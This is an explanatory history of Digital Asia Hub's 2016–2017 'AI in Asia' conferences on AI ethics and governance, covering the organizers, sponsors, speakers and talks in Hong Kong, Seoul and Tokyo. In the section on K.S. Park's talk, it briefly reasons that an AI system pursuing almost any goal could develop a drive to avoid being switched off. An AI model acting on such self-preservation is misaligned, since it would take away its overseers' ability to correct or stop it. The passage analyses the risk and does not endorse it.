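# Digital Asia Hub's "AI in Asia" conferences, 2016–2017

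## Who organized the conferences, and why

"AI in Asia" was a series of three conferences on the ethics, governance and social uses of artificial intelligence. Digital Asia Hub (the Hub), an independent non-profit research group in Hong Kong, organized the series with the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research center on the internet and society. The conferences took place over three and a half months and drew lawyers, computer scientists, ethicists, officials, company researchers and artists.

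| City | Date | Venue | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 21 November 2016 | Shun Hing College, University of Hong Kong | Broad questions for the region |
| Seoul | 16 December 2016 | Korea University | Ethics, safety and societal impact |
| Tokyo | 6–7 March 2017 | Waseda University | AI for social good |

Only the Tokyo conference took place in 2017, but people often date the whole series to that year, partly because of an error on the Digital Asia Hub's page about the Seoul conference. Digital Asia Hub's *AI in Asia* (2016) dates the Seoul event to "December 16, 2017", yet a few lines later it describes a Tokyo conference in March 2017 as still to come. The Hub's archive lists the post under 21 December 2016. Open Net Korea, a digital rights group that helped to host the Seoul event, has the right year on the programme, Open Net Korea's *AI in Asia* (2016), and published a post about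 the discussion on 27 December 2016.

### The Hub and its Harvard parent

The Hub was a year old when the series began, and it held an anniversary party on the evening of the Hong Kong conference. Harvard's Berkman Center (renamed the Berkman Klein Center in 2016) announced the Hub's launch in *New Research Hub Launches to Focus on Digital Asia*, dated 26 November 2015. The center and a group of academic, civil society and business partners had helped set up the Hub as a separate organization. It was to rely on donations from individuals, institutions and companies.

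The founders expected the Hub to take up digital rights, internet governance, open manufacturing, digital trade and mobile technology, among other topics. They did not list AI, and the closest they came was a reference to "trending technologies". So the Hub turned to AI during its first year.

Malavika Jayaram, the Hub's first executive director, organized the series. She is a technology lawyer who had spent eight years in London, at the law firm Allen & Overy and at Citigroup. She was then a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center for three years, working on privacy, identity, biometrics and data ethics. According to the Hub, she had also taught India's first course on information technology and law, in 1997, and helped start the privacy programme at the Centre for Internet & Society in India.

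The Hub wrote that it held the conferences "in collaboration with" the Berkman Klein Center, whose executive director, Urs Gasser, also chaired the Hub's board. Digital Asia Hub's *Board of Management* (2016) explains that the board made the Hub's main financial, research and governance decisions together with a steering committee and the Hub's executive director. The other two inaugural board members were Michael Best, who directed a United Nations University institute in Macao, and Yuen Ying Chan, founder of the journalism school at the University of Hong Kong. All three served in a personal capacity, and the Hub was legally and financially independent. The Berkman Klein Center's *Digital Asia Hub* page still lists the Hub among the center's projects, with the label "Spunoff".

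### What the organizers wanted

The most detailed plan for the series is a concept note by the Hub, which Toshie Takahashi, the Waseda University professor who was local organizer for Tokyo, posted on a Harvard-hosted blog under the heading "Digital Asia Hub's *AI for Social Good*". The note is undated, but the Hub probably wrote it in the weeks between the first two conferences, because it describes Hong Kong mostly in the past tense and gives Seoul a "tentative title". Its remarks on Hong Kong are therefore partly hindsight, while those on Seoul and Tokyo are plans made beforehand.

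The Hub gave the project four goals:

- to build capacity in the Asia-Pacific region for thinking through what AI would mean;
- to engage established experts and also find new people, products and services in Asia's AI scene;
- to support more critical discussion of AI's benefits, while being "pragmatic" about regulation and risk;
- to identify topics for later research in law and policy, such as economic benefits, liability, social and ethical effects, security and trust.

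These are the aims of an organization trying to start a field. None commits the Hub to a policy position, and only the last describes something readers could later check for, a list of research topics.

Each city's conference had a different purpose. Hong Kong's was for "big picture" questions, with the widest mix of disciplines. The Hub wanted to discuss what would drive the adoption of AI, which industries it would change most, and what automation would do to jobs, particularly in Greater China and South Asia. It also wanted to discuss the prospects for developing economies such as India, and how governments could support AI start-ups without giving up privacy, safety and public trust. It planned to raise these topics at a high level in Hong Kong, then develop them at two smaller, more tightly curated events.

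The Seoul conference would go deeper into ethics, responsible development and social and economic effects. According to the note, the Hub wanted to look at games and entertainment alongside health and transport, reasoning that playful uses of AI tend to get people used to the technology and so help legitimize more serious uses later. The Go match between the AI system AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, held in Seoul in March 2016, may well have inspired this idea, although the note does not mention it. The Hub also planned to discuss emerging economies whose laws and institutions were too weak to secure accountability, privacy and consumer protection. The tentative title was "AI – Ethics, Economics and Societal Impact", but by December "Safety" had replaced "Economics".

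The Tokyo conference was meant to focus on the benefits of AI. The Hub thought Japan was ideal for this because of its domestic robots, its sophisticated healthcare for an ageing population and young people's readiness to adopt new technology. Because ethics, privacy and security had already been discussed in Seoul, the organizers hoped for more "blue sky thinking" in Japan on personalized services, targeted healthcare, energy-efficient infrastructure and perhaps smart cities. If harms are discussed in one country and benefits in another, the second audience may never hear the objections. In practice the division was not strict. The Hub wrote that Tokyo should also consider how to minimize harm, and the final programme included sessions on governance and biomedical ethics.

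A second statement of purpose comes from December 2017, nine months after Tokyo, when the Hub presented the series at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. In the session description, published by the Internet Governance Forum (2017), the Hub wrote that it had set out to investigate whether people in Asia imagined and built the future of AI differently. It listed more specific questions:

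- Was the focus on health, ageing and augmentation (using machines to extend what people can do) uniquely Asian?
- Was it unremarkable that intelligent machines had no "creep factor" in cultures whose stories were already full of spirits and mythical beings?
- Did the absence of legal safeguards give the region a competitive edge by encouraging innovation, or was it a regulatory gap?

The question about safeguards is the sharpest of these, because it raises the possibility that weak law might have been helping Asian AI companies. In the concept note, the Hub had treated weak legal frameworks only as a problem to address. The "creep factor" question has no counterpart in the note. The Hub may have drawn it partly from what speakers said at the conferences and later presented it as a starting point. The question also rests on the assumption that Asian publics found intelligent machines less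 unsettling, which itself needs evidence.

The Hub also wanted people to discuss ethics before governments wrote rules that "baked in the business case for AI" and ignored the harm to people. It considered this especially important in Asia, where it thought commercial interests could quietly override dignity, autonomy and human rights.

Jayaram put the motive more bluntly in the session itself. According to the live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence in Asia* (2017), she said the organizers had grown bored with old science fiction dystopias shaping the discussion of AI, since many of those stories made little sense in much of Asia. She also complained that technologists had a "strangle hold" on the subject in Asia, with policymakers second and the humanities far behind. This explains why artists and social scientists appeared on programmes that might otherwise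 have gone to engineers and lawyers.

### Who supported the series

Between the Seoul and Tokyo conferences, the Digital Asia Hub published a list of 14 supporters of the series. Most were universities, public bodies and non-profits:

- **Hong Kong:** two parts of the University of Hong Kong (Shun Hing College and the Journalism and Media Studies Centre); the city's Maritime Museum; and the media art organization Videotage.
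- **South Korea:** the Supreme Court, Korea University, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, the Software Policy & Research Institute and Open Net Korea.
- **Companies:** Google APAC (Google's Asia-Pacific business), the Indian job-search site Babajob and the start-up accelerator Zeroth.ai.
- **Others:** the curator Dani Admiss and the Center for Internet and Society, presumably the Indian institute where Jayaram was a fellow.

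The Tokyo conference had its own partners. In the agenda, the Digital Asia Hub (2017) thanked Google APAC for "series support" and several institutions for "event support", including a research institute at Waseda University, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the national communications research institute NICT, the telecoms company NTT, KDDI Research and an ethics initiative of the engineering body IEEE.

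In a later page on its AI events from 2016 to 2019, the Digital Asia Hub repeated its earlier list of supporters and added two: DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The page also covers a science fiction project, a roundtable with Latin American experts and a January 2019 conference on fairness and accountability, and the Hub did not specify which supporters backed which events. The German foundation was probably added because it helped to pay for the 2019 conference, as the Digital Asia Hub (2019) acknowledged at the time. DeepMind may have been added for a similar reason. Neither name appears in the acknowledgements from 2016 and 2017, and the later page is not enough evidence to call DeepMind a sponsor of the three conferences.

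Google's support is much better documented. It covered the whole series, and Google had a clear commercial interest in how Asian governments and publics received AI. The Hub did not publish the amount or say whether the support was cash or something else. The Maritime Museum, for example, hosted the evening reception in Hong Kong, so its contribution may have been only the room. Google employees were on the programmes in Seoul and Tokyo, and an NTT executive had the closing keynote slot on the first day in Tokyo. The organizers also included critics of the industry, with one talk on the Seoul programme titled "Proprietary AI vs. Humanity". None of this settles whether sponsors influenced the agenda, because they could have affected which topics the organizers never proposed, and those would not appear in a printed programme.

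### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

Between the Seoul and Tokyo conferences, the Berkman Klein Center became one of two anchors of a much larger project, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative (the Initiative). The Initiative, which early documents call the AI Fund, was both a research programme and a philanthropic fund. Its donors announced it on 10 January 2017, with the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab as its founding academic institutions. According to Omidyar Network's press release, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the fund started with $27 million: $10 million each from Omidyar Network and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation, and $1 million each from the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta. In a later evaluation, Etulain, Barry and Horváth put the sum raised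 by 2017 at $26 million. They left Pallotta off their list of donors, which accounts for the difference.

Despite the Harvard connection, two of the three AI in Asia conferences could not have been products of the Initiative, because they took place before it was announced. The Hong Kong conference was seven weeks before the announcement, and the Seoul conference was more than three weeks before it.

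The Tokyo conference took place eight weeks after the Initiative was announced, so the Initiative could conceivably have funded it, but there is no evidence that it did. The Hub posted the Tokyo agenda on 27 February 2017, after the announcement, and did not list the Initiative among the supporters. This is some evidence against Initiative funding, because the Hub did credit the Initiative by name for the 2019 conference. The Initiative's grants also appear to have come later. Etulain and colleagues cite a joint proposal from the two anchor institutions dated 12 April 2017, five weeks after Tokyo, and a first-year grant agreement with the Berkman Klein Center dated 18 September. TechCrunch (2017) reported the first round of grants on 11 July. The Hub received one of them, for future work.

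The Berkman Klein Center treated the two efforts as separate. In June 2017 it held another AI workshop in Seoul, again with the Hub as a partner. Its *Global AI Dialogue Series* (2017) describes this workshop as the first of a new series and as part of the AI Fund. The two Seoul workshops took place within seven months of each other and had overlapping hosts, so they are easy to confuse. This may be another reason why people date AI in Asia to 2017.

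The conferences and the Initiative did share people and concerns. Gasser led one of the Initiative's anchor institutions while chairing the Hub. The donors were working out their plans in 2016, when the Hub was preparing its series. Both projects aimed to bring lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars into a discussion that engineers dominated.

They also had similar ideas about which problems mattered. In February 2017, a few weeks before Tokyo, Gasser told a student reporter for The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that his center was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", by which he meant human-like intelligent systems. He was more concerned with algorithms that already affected people's lives, and cited unfair treatment of minorities by courts and banks and the spread of fake news on social media. Gasser was speaking for the Berkman Klein Center, not the Hub, but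 the Hub's concept note has the same emphasis. It covers jobs, privacy, liability, consumer protection and the safety of users, and doesn't mention people losing control of advanced AI. "Safety" in the title of the Seoul conference therefore probably doesn't refer to that risk.

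## Hong Kong and Seoul, November and December 2016

### Hong Kong, 21 November

The fullest account of the Hong Kong conference is *Encounters with Other Intelligences* (Watson, 2016), an essay for a Hub newsletter that came out on 2 December. Sara Watson, a technology critic and the Hub's writer-in-residence, helped to run the conference, leading the opening exercise and giving a short talk. Her essay records a friendly insider's impressions and covers only one of the afternoon's discussion groups, but it includes her doubts.

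Watson ran the opening exercise with Tim Maly, a friend from her time at the Berkman Center. People in some groups described a smart device they had recently come across, while those in other groups named a character from childhood, mythology or folklore whose personality might suit an AI assistant. They wrote the devices and characters on index cards, and the organizers combined the two sets. People then had to imagine using a device that had been taken over by the personality of the character paired with it.

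One participant, who had worked on music recommendation, drew facial recognition and the spirit of Burning Man, the desert festival in Nevada. Burning Man is not a folk character, so people evidently took the instructions loosely. Watson found it hard not to imagine cameras identifying people at the festival. She thought it would be "just the wrong place" for such cameras, because people go there in costume to be whoever they want, and a face scan could link them to their lives back home.

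Rahul Batra spoke about machine learning and language processing for Burmese. Mobile phone use was growing fast in Myanmar, and Watson wrote that misinformation and hate speech on Facebook had spread anti-Muslim sentiment and a wave of violence against the Rohingya minority. She saw this as an early sign of a global problem that machine learning was arguably helping to cause and might also help to solve. She did not explain the connection with language processing, but presumably software cannot filter hate speech in a language it handles badly.

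The curator Dani Admiss presented art about AI, including Matthieu Cherubini's *Ethical Autonomous Vehicles*, which imagines customers choosing a self-driving car by the ethical principles it follows. The work builds on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Cherubini's idea would let buyers make that choice instead of manufacturers, but pedestrians would still have no say, though they would bear much of the risk.

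In the afternoon, participants split into groups on topics such as intellectual property, governance and creativity. Watson joined the creativity group, which asked whether an AI system could deserve credit for creative work if its developers had set all its constraints, and whether developers could design a system to break the rules creatively. The group thought people might still have to judge which outputs were really creative, and found partnerships between people and machines more interesting in the near term. Watson noticed that even this discussion relied on a Western idea of the lone genius, when creativity could also be collaborative.

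One of Watson's main concerns was that engineers often could not explain why a machine-learning system had produced a particular result. Gasser said in his summing-up that human behaviour is hard to model and that the model's output is hard to understand. Watson added that companies kept many systems proprietary. The only suggestion in early European discussions of a "right to explanation" had been that an unexplained decision would not be binding, which she called "a feeble shrug". She offered no alternative beyond calling for more imaginative thinking.

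The day ended with a reception at the Maritime Museum, which, according to Digital Asia Hub, included a panel discussion and a pop-up art show. Jayaram described the show a year later at the Internet Governance Forum. Some artists had used AI to make their work, and others had criticized the technology. One exhibit was about a Hong Kong campaign against litter, which she said had used DNA from discarded cups and other rubbish to generate the faces of the people who dropped them. She also recalled that a computer science professor kept asking why the conference had an art show, but told her by the end of the evening that it was the only part that had been new to him.

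### The Seoul programme, 16 December

The Seoul conference had five Korean partners: Korea University's Legal Research Institute, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), Open Net Korea and the Judicial Policy Research Institute, which belongs to the country's Supreme Court. That institute's president, Moon Hyuk Ho, was due to close the day. Judges had a practical interest in AI, since they would eventually have to hear disputes over self-driving cars and automated decisions.

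The Digital Asia Hub programme had four main sessions. Its principal talks were:

| Session | Speakers and titles |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Madeleine Clare Elish (Columbia University), "An AI Pattern Language"; Yun-Myung Kim (SPRi), "Can AI Learn Ethics?"; Peter Asaro (The New School), "What AI Ethics can Learn from Robot Ethics and Machine Ethics"; Chi-Hyung Jeon (KAIST), "Algorithmification of Ethics" |
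| Law | Urs Gasser (Harvard), no title; Keechang Kim (Korea University), "Legal Issues of Autonomous Vehicles"; K.S. Park (Korea University), "Granting Rights and Responsibility on Robots" |
| Safety and social impact | Sung-Bae Cho (Yonsei University), "Safety of AI or AI for Safety"; Yun-Gyung Cheong (Sungkyunkwan University), "AI for safe online game chats"; Steve Wilson (Constellation Research), "The limits of algorithms and the implications for AI safety"; Toshie Takahashi (Waseda University), on robots and the Tokyo Olympics |
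| Transparency | Reuben Binns (University of Oxford), "Algorithmic transparency as public reason"; TH Schee (Open Knowledge Foundation), on AI and open data; Yoon-Chung Kim (KISTEP), "Technology Assessment of AI" |

Open Net Korea published the text of Park's talk, and Takahashi recorded in *Talked on "Robots on the road to Tokyo Olympics 2020"* that she had given hers. For most of the other talks, the programme shows only what the organizers planned.

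Digital Asia Hub confirmed afterwards that Gasser and Jin-Hyung Kim, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, gave the opening keynotes. Neither keynote has a title in the programme. Jayaram later told the Internet Governance Forum about a Seoul keynote on living with other intelligences. The speaker, whom she did not name, said that people in the region had always lived with spirits and with gods who had personalities, so a machine with a personality did not seem alien. This talk probably influenced the Hub's later question about whether AI had a "creep factor" in Asia.

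### Reuben Binns on public reason

Binns's remarks were probably similar to his paper on the same theme, *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017). A philosophy journal received the paper four days after the conference, although he may have revised it before publication. In it, Binns argued that organizations should have to justify automated decisions by principles that all reasonable people could accept.

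Binns's main example is a bank whose software turns down a loan application. Under his definition, the bank is accountable to the applicant if it must justify the decision and may face some sanction if the applicant finds the justification inadequate. The bank might cite its model's past success, the science behind a psychometric test or, more fancifully, divine providence. If the applicant rejects the justification, it is unclear whose standards should apply. Accountability could become a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if the applicant's do, people with unusual views could block even an accurate and responsible system.

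Binns looked for a solution in "public reason", an idea from political philosophy most closely associated with John Rawls. It requires people to justify common rules by shared principles, without relying on religious or moral doctrines that others could reasonably reject. Binns applied this to both the values and the factual assumptions in an automated system. For example, an insurer might find that women drive more safely on average. If being a woman does not itself cause safer driving, the correlation may be a weaker justification for charging women less.

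Binns's test is what reasonable people could accept, so it does not give everyone affected a veto. It applies to complaints as well as decisions. Suppose landlords have long favoured tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from the data behind its scoring system. A tenant who used to benefit may be unhappy with the new score, but has no valid complaint under public reason.

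But principles everyone can accept may be too general to settle how a system should work. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, pointed out that Rawls meant public reason for fundamental questions about a society's constitution. They considered software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its designers have to weigh the harm of detaining people who would have committed no crime against the harm of releasing people who will. Reasonable people disagree about that balance, and principles of equality or basic liberty don't determine how much weight each harm should get. Stone and Mittelstadt thought democratic authorization, in which people have equal influence over the decision, was more promising.

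They allowed that public reason might still work for systems so important that they have become part of society's basic structure, and for fairly uniform groups, such as members of one profession, who already share many beliefs. A broader reply is that Binns presented public reason as a constraint, and a constraint can rule out bad justifications without choosing among the rest. The bank could not defend refusing people because of their religion, even if public reason doesn't determine how many reliable borrowers it may wrongly turn away. This reply works, but it makes the theory less ambitious, because Binns wanted public reason to resolve conflicts between the people who run systems and the people subject to them, and many of those conflicts would remain.

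Binns also addressed the concern raised in Hong Kong that nobody may be able to explain a system's output. He said that many systems use simpler models, such as decision trees, and that researchers were finding ways to explain individual outputs of complex ones. If an organization could say only that a neural network had produced the decision, people might conclude that its justification "fails by default". This response resembles the European remedy that Watson had dismissed, and her criticism has some merit here because an applicant who successfully challenges the bank's justification still doesn't have a loan. Binns also endorsed a stronger response, asking whether anyone should build such a system at all.

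He added that a system's goals can matter more than its inner workings. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) later developed this idea, recommending that organizations publish principles stating what a model is meant to do and what it will not do when explaining each decision is infeasible. Pamuk also develops it in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that governments should justify whole systems, including how they distribute benefits and burdens. But Pamuk criticizes Binns for treating citizens as passive recipients of justifications, and argues that citizens should be able to contest those justifications through politics.

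### Madeleine Clare Elish on how companies handled these problems

Elish's talk shared its title with *An AI Pattern Language* (Elish and Hwang, 2016), a short book published eleven weeks earlier. For the book, Elish and Hwang interviewed people in the AI industry about the social problems they faced and how they responded. They took its form from the architect Christopher Alexander's *A Pattern Language* (1977), which had inspired them to look for a common vocabulary of problems and possible solutions.

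Elish and Hwang described 13 responses, or "patterns", to four challenges: persuading users of a company's good intentions, protecting privacy, getting people to keep using a system, and showing that it was accurate. Some were practical. The founder of an investment start-up had realized that software that always placed clients' trades in alphabetical order would give some clients a small advantage over time. One common solution was to randomize the order. A facial recognition company estimated shoppers' age and sex on a device in the store, sent on only that information and did not save the image.

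A contrasting pattern was to ignore anxiety about privacy as a "red herring". The founder of a machine-learning company called privacy "a historical construct". The founder of a facial recognition company said that people in emerging markets did not always care about privacy as much as Americans did. That founder had a commercial interest in this view, and the Seoul audience would have been well placed to question it.

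Elish and Hwang's book is best read as evidence of how companies thought in 2016, and they did not present the patterns as recommendations. Many of their interviewees were concerned with what would reassure customers, whereas Binns asked what would justify a decision to those customers. A company can reassure customers without justifying its decisions, for example by making a recommendation feel "powered by people" while revealing little about how it works.

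### K.S. Park on robots and responsibility

Park's talk is the easiest to reconstruct, because Open Net Korea published his text four days later in *No Worries About AI Robots, for Now* (2016). He asked whether a robot could be responsible for its mistakes. For machines that people own and control, such as self-driving cars, he thought the programmers were obviously responsible. This overlooks manufacturers, owners and users, who may also be at fault.

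Park argued that a more independent machine could be held responsible only if it had interests, because to hold something responsible is to take away something in which it has an interest. Civil liability takes money and criminal liability takes freedom. Nobody can hold a rock responsible, because it has no interest in either. He rejected free will as the test for whether a machine has interests, because a lioness deciding to hunt a zebra seems no less free than a person deciding to have coffee. He also rejected intelligence, because babies have a human status that equally intelligent animals lack. He suggested a will to survive instead, especially where resources are scarce.

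Park doubted that people would build machines with this instinct, since such machines might compete with humanity. If people did, perhaps to settle Mars, he expected them to limit the machines' code and resources. His argument is weak where it assumes that someone would have to build in the instinct. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Self-preservation might therefore emerge without anyone intending it.

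### What "safety" meant in Seoul

Park gave this talk in the session on law. Judging by the titles, the session on safety was mostly about other things. Cheong's talk was about using AI to make people safer in online game chat. Wilson's title suggests a talk about the limits of algorithms and the dangers that follow. Jayaram later summed up the Seoul conference as having "a lot of conversations around privacy and security", which she connected with building trust.

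Cho's title, "Safety of AI or AI for Safety", set the two approaches side by side. Park discussed the talk at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2017, without naming Cho. As he remembered it, the point was that too many people were asking whether AI was safe when AI could make other things safer.

This bothered Park because he had noticed that Asian countries tended to value AI more for its economic than its social potential, and he did not want Cho's argument to become part of that trend. He considered the issue urgent because welfare systems in the region were weaker than in Europe. He put taxes at about 25% of GDP in South Korea and 27% in Japan, and feared that governments pursuing AI for growth could do little about the inequality it caused.

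Park's concern about inequality doesn't depend on Cho's title, and the title is poor evidence for the trend he described. Using AI to make people safer can be a social aim, as with Cheong's game chats. A better objection to Cho's point, if Park remembered it correctly, is that the two kinds of safety are connected. A chat filter meant to keep people safe is itself unsafe or unreliable if it misses threats or blocks harmless players.

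The programme also listed Chris Olah, then at Google, who worked on safety in a more technical sense. He had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper about preventing accidents in machine-learning systems. He was due to give a short talk by video after the session on law. The programme gives his talk the same title as Park's, "Granting Rights and Responsibility on Robots". This is almost certainly a copying error, because the title closely fits Park's text, including the shorter version in Open Net Korea's *Quandary of Holding Robots Responsible* (2016).

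It is not known whether Olah spoke or what his actual subject was. According to a biography in MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar*, he focused on both safety and the interpretability of neural networks during his five years at Google Brain, so his job doesn't show which of the two, if either, he had planned to discuss.

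## Tokyo, March 2017

The Tokyo conference lasted two days, twice as long as the earlier ones. The first day, 6 March, was a public symposium at Waseda University, in a hall with room for 400. The second was for invited guests, and the organizers planned for about 40 specialists. According to the Digital Asia Hub event page, both days would have simultaneous interpretation, and the first would end with an "Art Night" featuring the computer graphics artist Yoichiro Kawaguchi. These were plans, and actual attendance may have differed.

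Toshie Takahashi, the local organizer, chaired the first day, and Jayaram chaired the second. The day after the conference, Takahashi posted *Co-hosting AI In Asia Tokyo* (2017), which listed much the same partners as the agenda. The government and industry partners (Japan's communications ministry, NICT, NTT and KDDI) together had six people on the programme.

The final programme from Digital Asia Hub (2017) had five panels:

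| Panel | Speakers |
|---|---|
| AI for social good | Bettina Berendt (University of Leuven), Shinji Nishimoto (NICT), Naomi Inoue (KDDI Research), Danit Gal (Tencent and Peking University) |
| Governance and government | Ryan Budish (Berkman Klein Center), Masaki Fukuda (communications ministry), Michael Veale (University College London), Norio Murakami (Norio Murakami Office) |
| Health and biomedical ethics | Katherine Chou and Lily Peng (Google), Satchit Balsari (Harvard), Brent Mittelstadt (University of Oxford), Yoshihiro Ohta (University of Tokyo) |
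| Labour, creativity and authorship | Winifred Poster (Washington University), Andres Guadamuz (University of Sussex), Eisaku Maeda (NTT), Hiroshi Ishiguro (Osaka University) |
| An agenda for 2020 and beyond (second day) | Satoshi Kurihara (University of Electro-Communications), Masahiro Fujita (Sony), Celina Beatriz (ITS Rio), Kentaro Torisawa (NICT) |

Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, had the opening keynote. Takahashi later wrote that 26 people spoke, close to the number on the programme, so most of the listed speakers probably came.

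Unlike the Seoul programme, this one lists almost no titles for individual talks. The panel titles are a poor guide to what the talks covered, since an earlier Digital Asia Hub agenda listed the same four speakers for the social good panel but called it "Vocabularies, Language and Learning". The speakers' backgrounds are a better guide. Veale studied the responsible use of machine learning in the public sector. Mittelstadt worked on the ethics of biomedical data, and later co-wrote the criticism of Binns's theory of public reason. Gal was the only speaker from a Chinese company or university. Ishiguro, a roboticist known for his androids, shared a panel with Guadamuz, an intellectual property lawyer.

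### Google's study of diabetic eye disease

Peng had co-authored a study by Google researchers, published in the medical journal JAMA a few months earlier, and she may well have presented it in Tokyo. The study was about diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina and can eventually cause blindness. Doctors can catch it early by examining photographs of the back of the eye, but a trained person has to look at each one.

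The researchers trained a neural network on 128,175 such photographs. They tested it on two other sets, one of 9,963 images from 4,997 patients and the other of 1,748 images from 874 patients, according to the review *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases*. The network had to pick out "referable" disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy or a swelling of the central retina serious enough to need a specialist. The correct answer for each image was the majority decision of a panel of at least seven American ophthalmologists.

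A second review, *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning*, gives the results at a setting chosen to keep false alarms low. The network detected 90.3% of the referable cases in the larger set and 87.0% in the smaller one (its sensitivity). It correctly ruled out referable disease in 98.1% and 98.5% of the other images (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 photographs showed referable disease, then at the larger set's rates the network would find about 90, miss about 10 and raise about 17 false alarms. A more sensitive setting would miss fewer cases but send more healthy people to a specialist.

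The study measured how well the algorithm agreed with doctors who looked at photographs. It did not test whether patients kept their sight, which also depends on whether they can get treatment. A 2019 study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, came closer to real conditions by testing an algorithm of this kind on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The algorithm found 97% of referable cases, compared with 74% for human graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. But the researchers excluded images that were too poor to grade, which clinics also have to deal with.

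The JAMA study became very influential. It has 368 citations per year, the most of any paper in *Overview of global publications on machine learning in diabetic retinopathy*, a survey of work from 2011 to 2021. It was also one of the most favourable examples of "AI for social good" that Google, the sponsor of the series, could have brought, because the disease is common and treatable and each photograph has a fairly clear right answer. Few of the other uses of AI on the programme, such as those in government, have all these advantages.

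### Japan's draft principles for AI research

Fukuda directed the policy research department of the communications ministry's research institute. The department was then drafting principles for AI research and development that Japan hoped other countries would adopt. The ministry had first proposed them at a meeting of G7 ministers in Japan in April 2016. In Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, there were eight:

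- **Transparency:** people should be able to explain and verify what a system does.
- **User assistance:** the system should help users and give them suitable opportunities to make choices.
- **Controllability:** humans should be able to control the system.
- **Security:** the system should be robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** the system should not endanger the lives or bodies of users or third parties.
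- **Privacy:** the system should not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
- **Ethics:** researchers should respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
- **Accountability:** developers should answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

The principles were for AI systems connected to networks. By "controllability", the ministry was at least partly addressing a more ordinary problem than superintelligent machines. In Fukuda's later research, which Osaka University (2022) summarized, the example of losing control is a system that becomes hard to control because it interacts with other systems.

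A week after the Waseda conference, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications held its own international forum on AI in Tokyo. In a presentation there, the ministry argued for international principles because the risks of a networked system can cross borders at once, while those of an unconnected one mostly stay where the system is. It also argued that governance should generally be non-binding, to protect innovation and fair competition.

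By the time Fukuda was due to speak, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had a list of issues but no finished draft. In December 2016 it had suggested one set of guidelines for all fields and separate ones for particular industries, and it took public comments until the end of January. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, replied that AI developers needed a "free and open environment" and asked how AI differed from existing computer systems, since there was no clear definition. That was a fair question, because developers cannot follow guidelines without knowing whether they apply.

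Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, gave the keynote on the second day at Waseda. According to Nikkei, he also chaired the ministry's subcommittee on the principles, so two of the people closest to the draft were on the programme. Slides for a January talk, apparently Hirano's (Chuo University, 2017), list public worries about AI, including uncontrollability, mass unemployment and a "singularity" around 2045. He concluded that there was a "need to persuade them to accept AI", and that "soft law", meaning non-binding principles, could help. This weakens the case for soft law, because if the principles are meant to win acceptance, they can succeed without making any system safer, and nobody can enforce them if they fail.

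At the Internet Governance Forum, Jayaram praised Japan for taking its ideas to an international forum before making national policy, so that whatever the region did would already be part of international processes. According to its own announcement, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published its draft guidelines, by then with nine principles, in July 2017. The new principle was collaboration between connected systems, which the ministry's secretariat had suggested the previous December. In October 2017 the ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held a conference on AI in Paris, according to Tsuchiya (2018). The Japanese government adopted a broader set of "human-centric" AI principles in March 2019 and proposed them to the G20 that year, according to the Japanese foundation JIPDEC (2023).

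The international strategy therefore got the principles a hearing, but people could agree on a list without agreeing on what it meant. In *Idiosyncrasies of the Japanese AI Principles*, Hatakeyama and Oiso compared the ministry's principles with others from around the world and found that items that looked identical could differ in substance, for example on emergencies and sustainability.

### Ethically Aligned Design

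The second day ended with an exercise on what academics should do next. The discussion text was *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the engineering body IEEE had published in December 2016 as a first version for public comment. In it, engineers and ethicists tried to agree on how designers of AI and autonomous systems should take human values into account. Its eight parts covered general principles, building values into systems, research methods, the safety of very advanced AI, personal data, autonomous weapons, economic and humanitarian issues, and law.

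Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Amy Johnson of MIT were to lead the exercise, which was scheduled for 80 minutes. The organizers had the executive summary translated into Japanese. Jayaram later explained that without a translation, people would not even be talking about the same things.

Udbhav Tiwari, of India's Centre for Internet & Society, gave a two-minute talk on the autonomous weapons section of *Ethically Aligned Design*, according to the centre's notice of the Digital Asia Hub event. The organizers may have used similar short talks to introduce other sections. *Ethically Aligned Design* called for meaningful human control over weapons, but the notice doesn't show whether Tiwari agreed. Two minutes was too short to settle what "meaningful" control requires, such as whether a person must approve each attack.

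Other workshops provide a better record of how Japanese readers received the document. In May 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *IEEE Workshop in Japan* (2017) collected comments from 44 people in universities, government, industry and the media. Matsuo took part as chair of the society's ethics committee. One scholar in the humanities or social sciences asked why the title used only "ethically", when researchers usually discuss ethical, legal and social issues together. The organizers deliberately listed the comments without merging them into a common Japanese position.

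### Robot dogs and immigrants

At the Internet Governance Forum nine months later, Jayaram told two stories from Tokyo. One was about a photograph of a priest conducting a temple funeral for Aibo robot dogs, which Sony had stopped supporting in 2014. Some owners had been so upset that they went to counselling. She thought the picture came from the Tokyo conference and said she would choose it to sum up the series. To her, the story showed that people in Asia saw technology as a companion as well as a tool.

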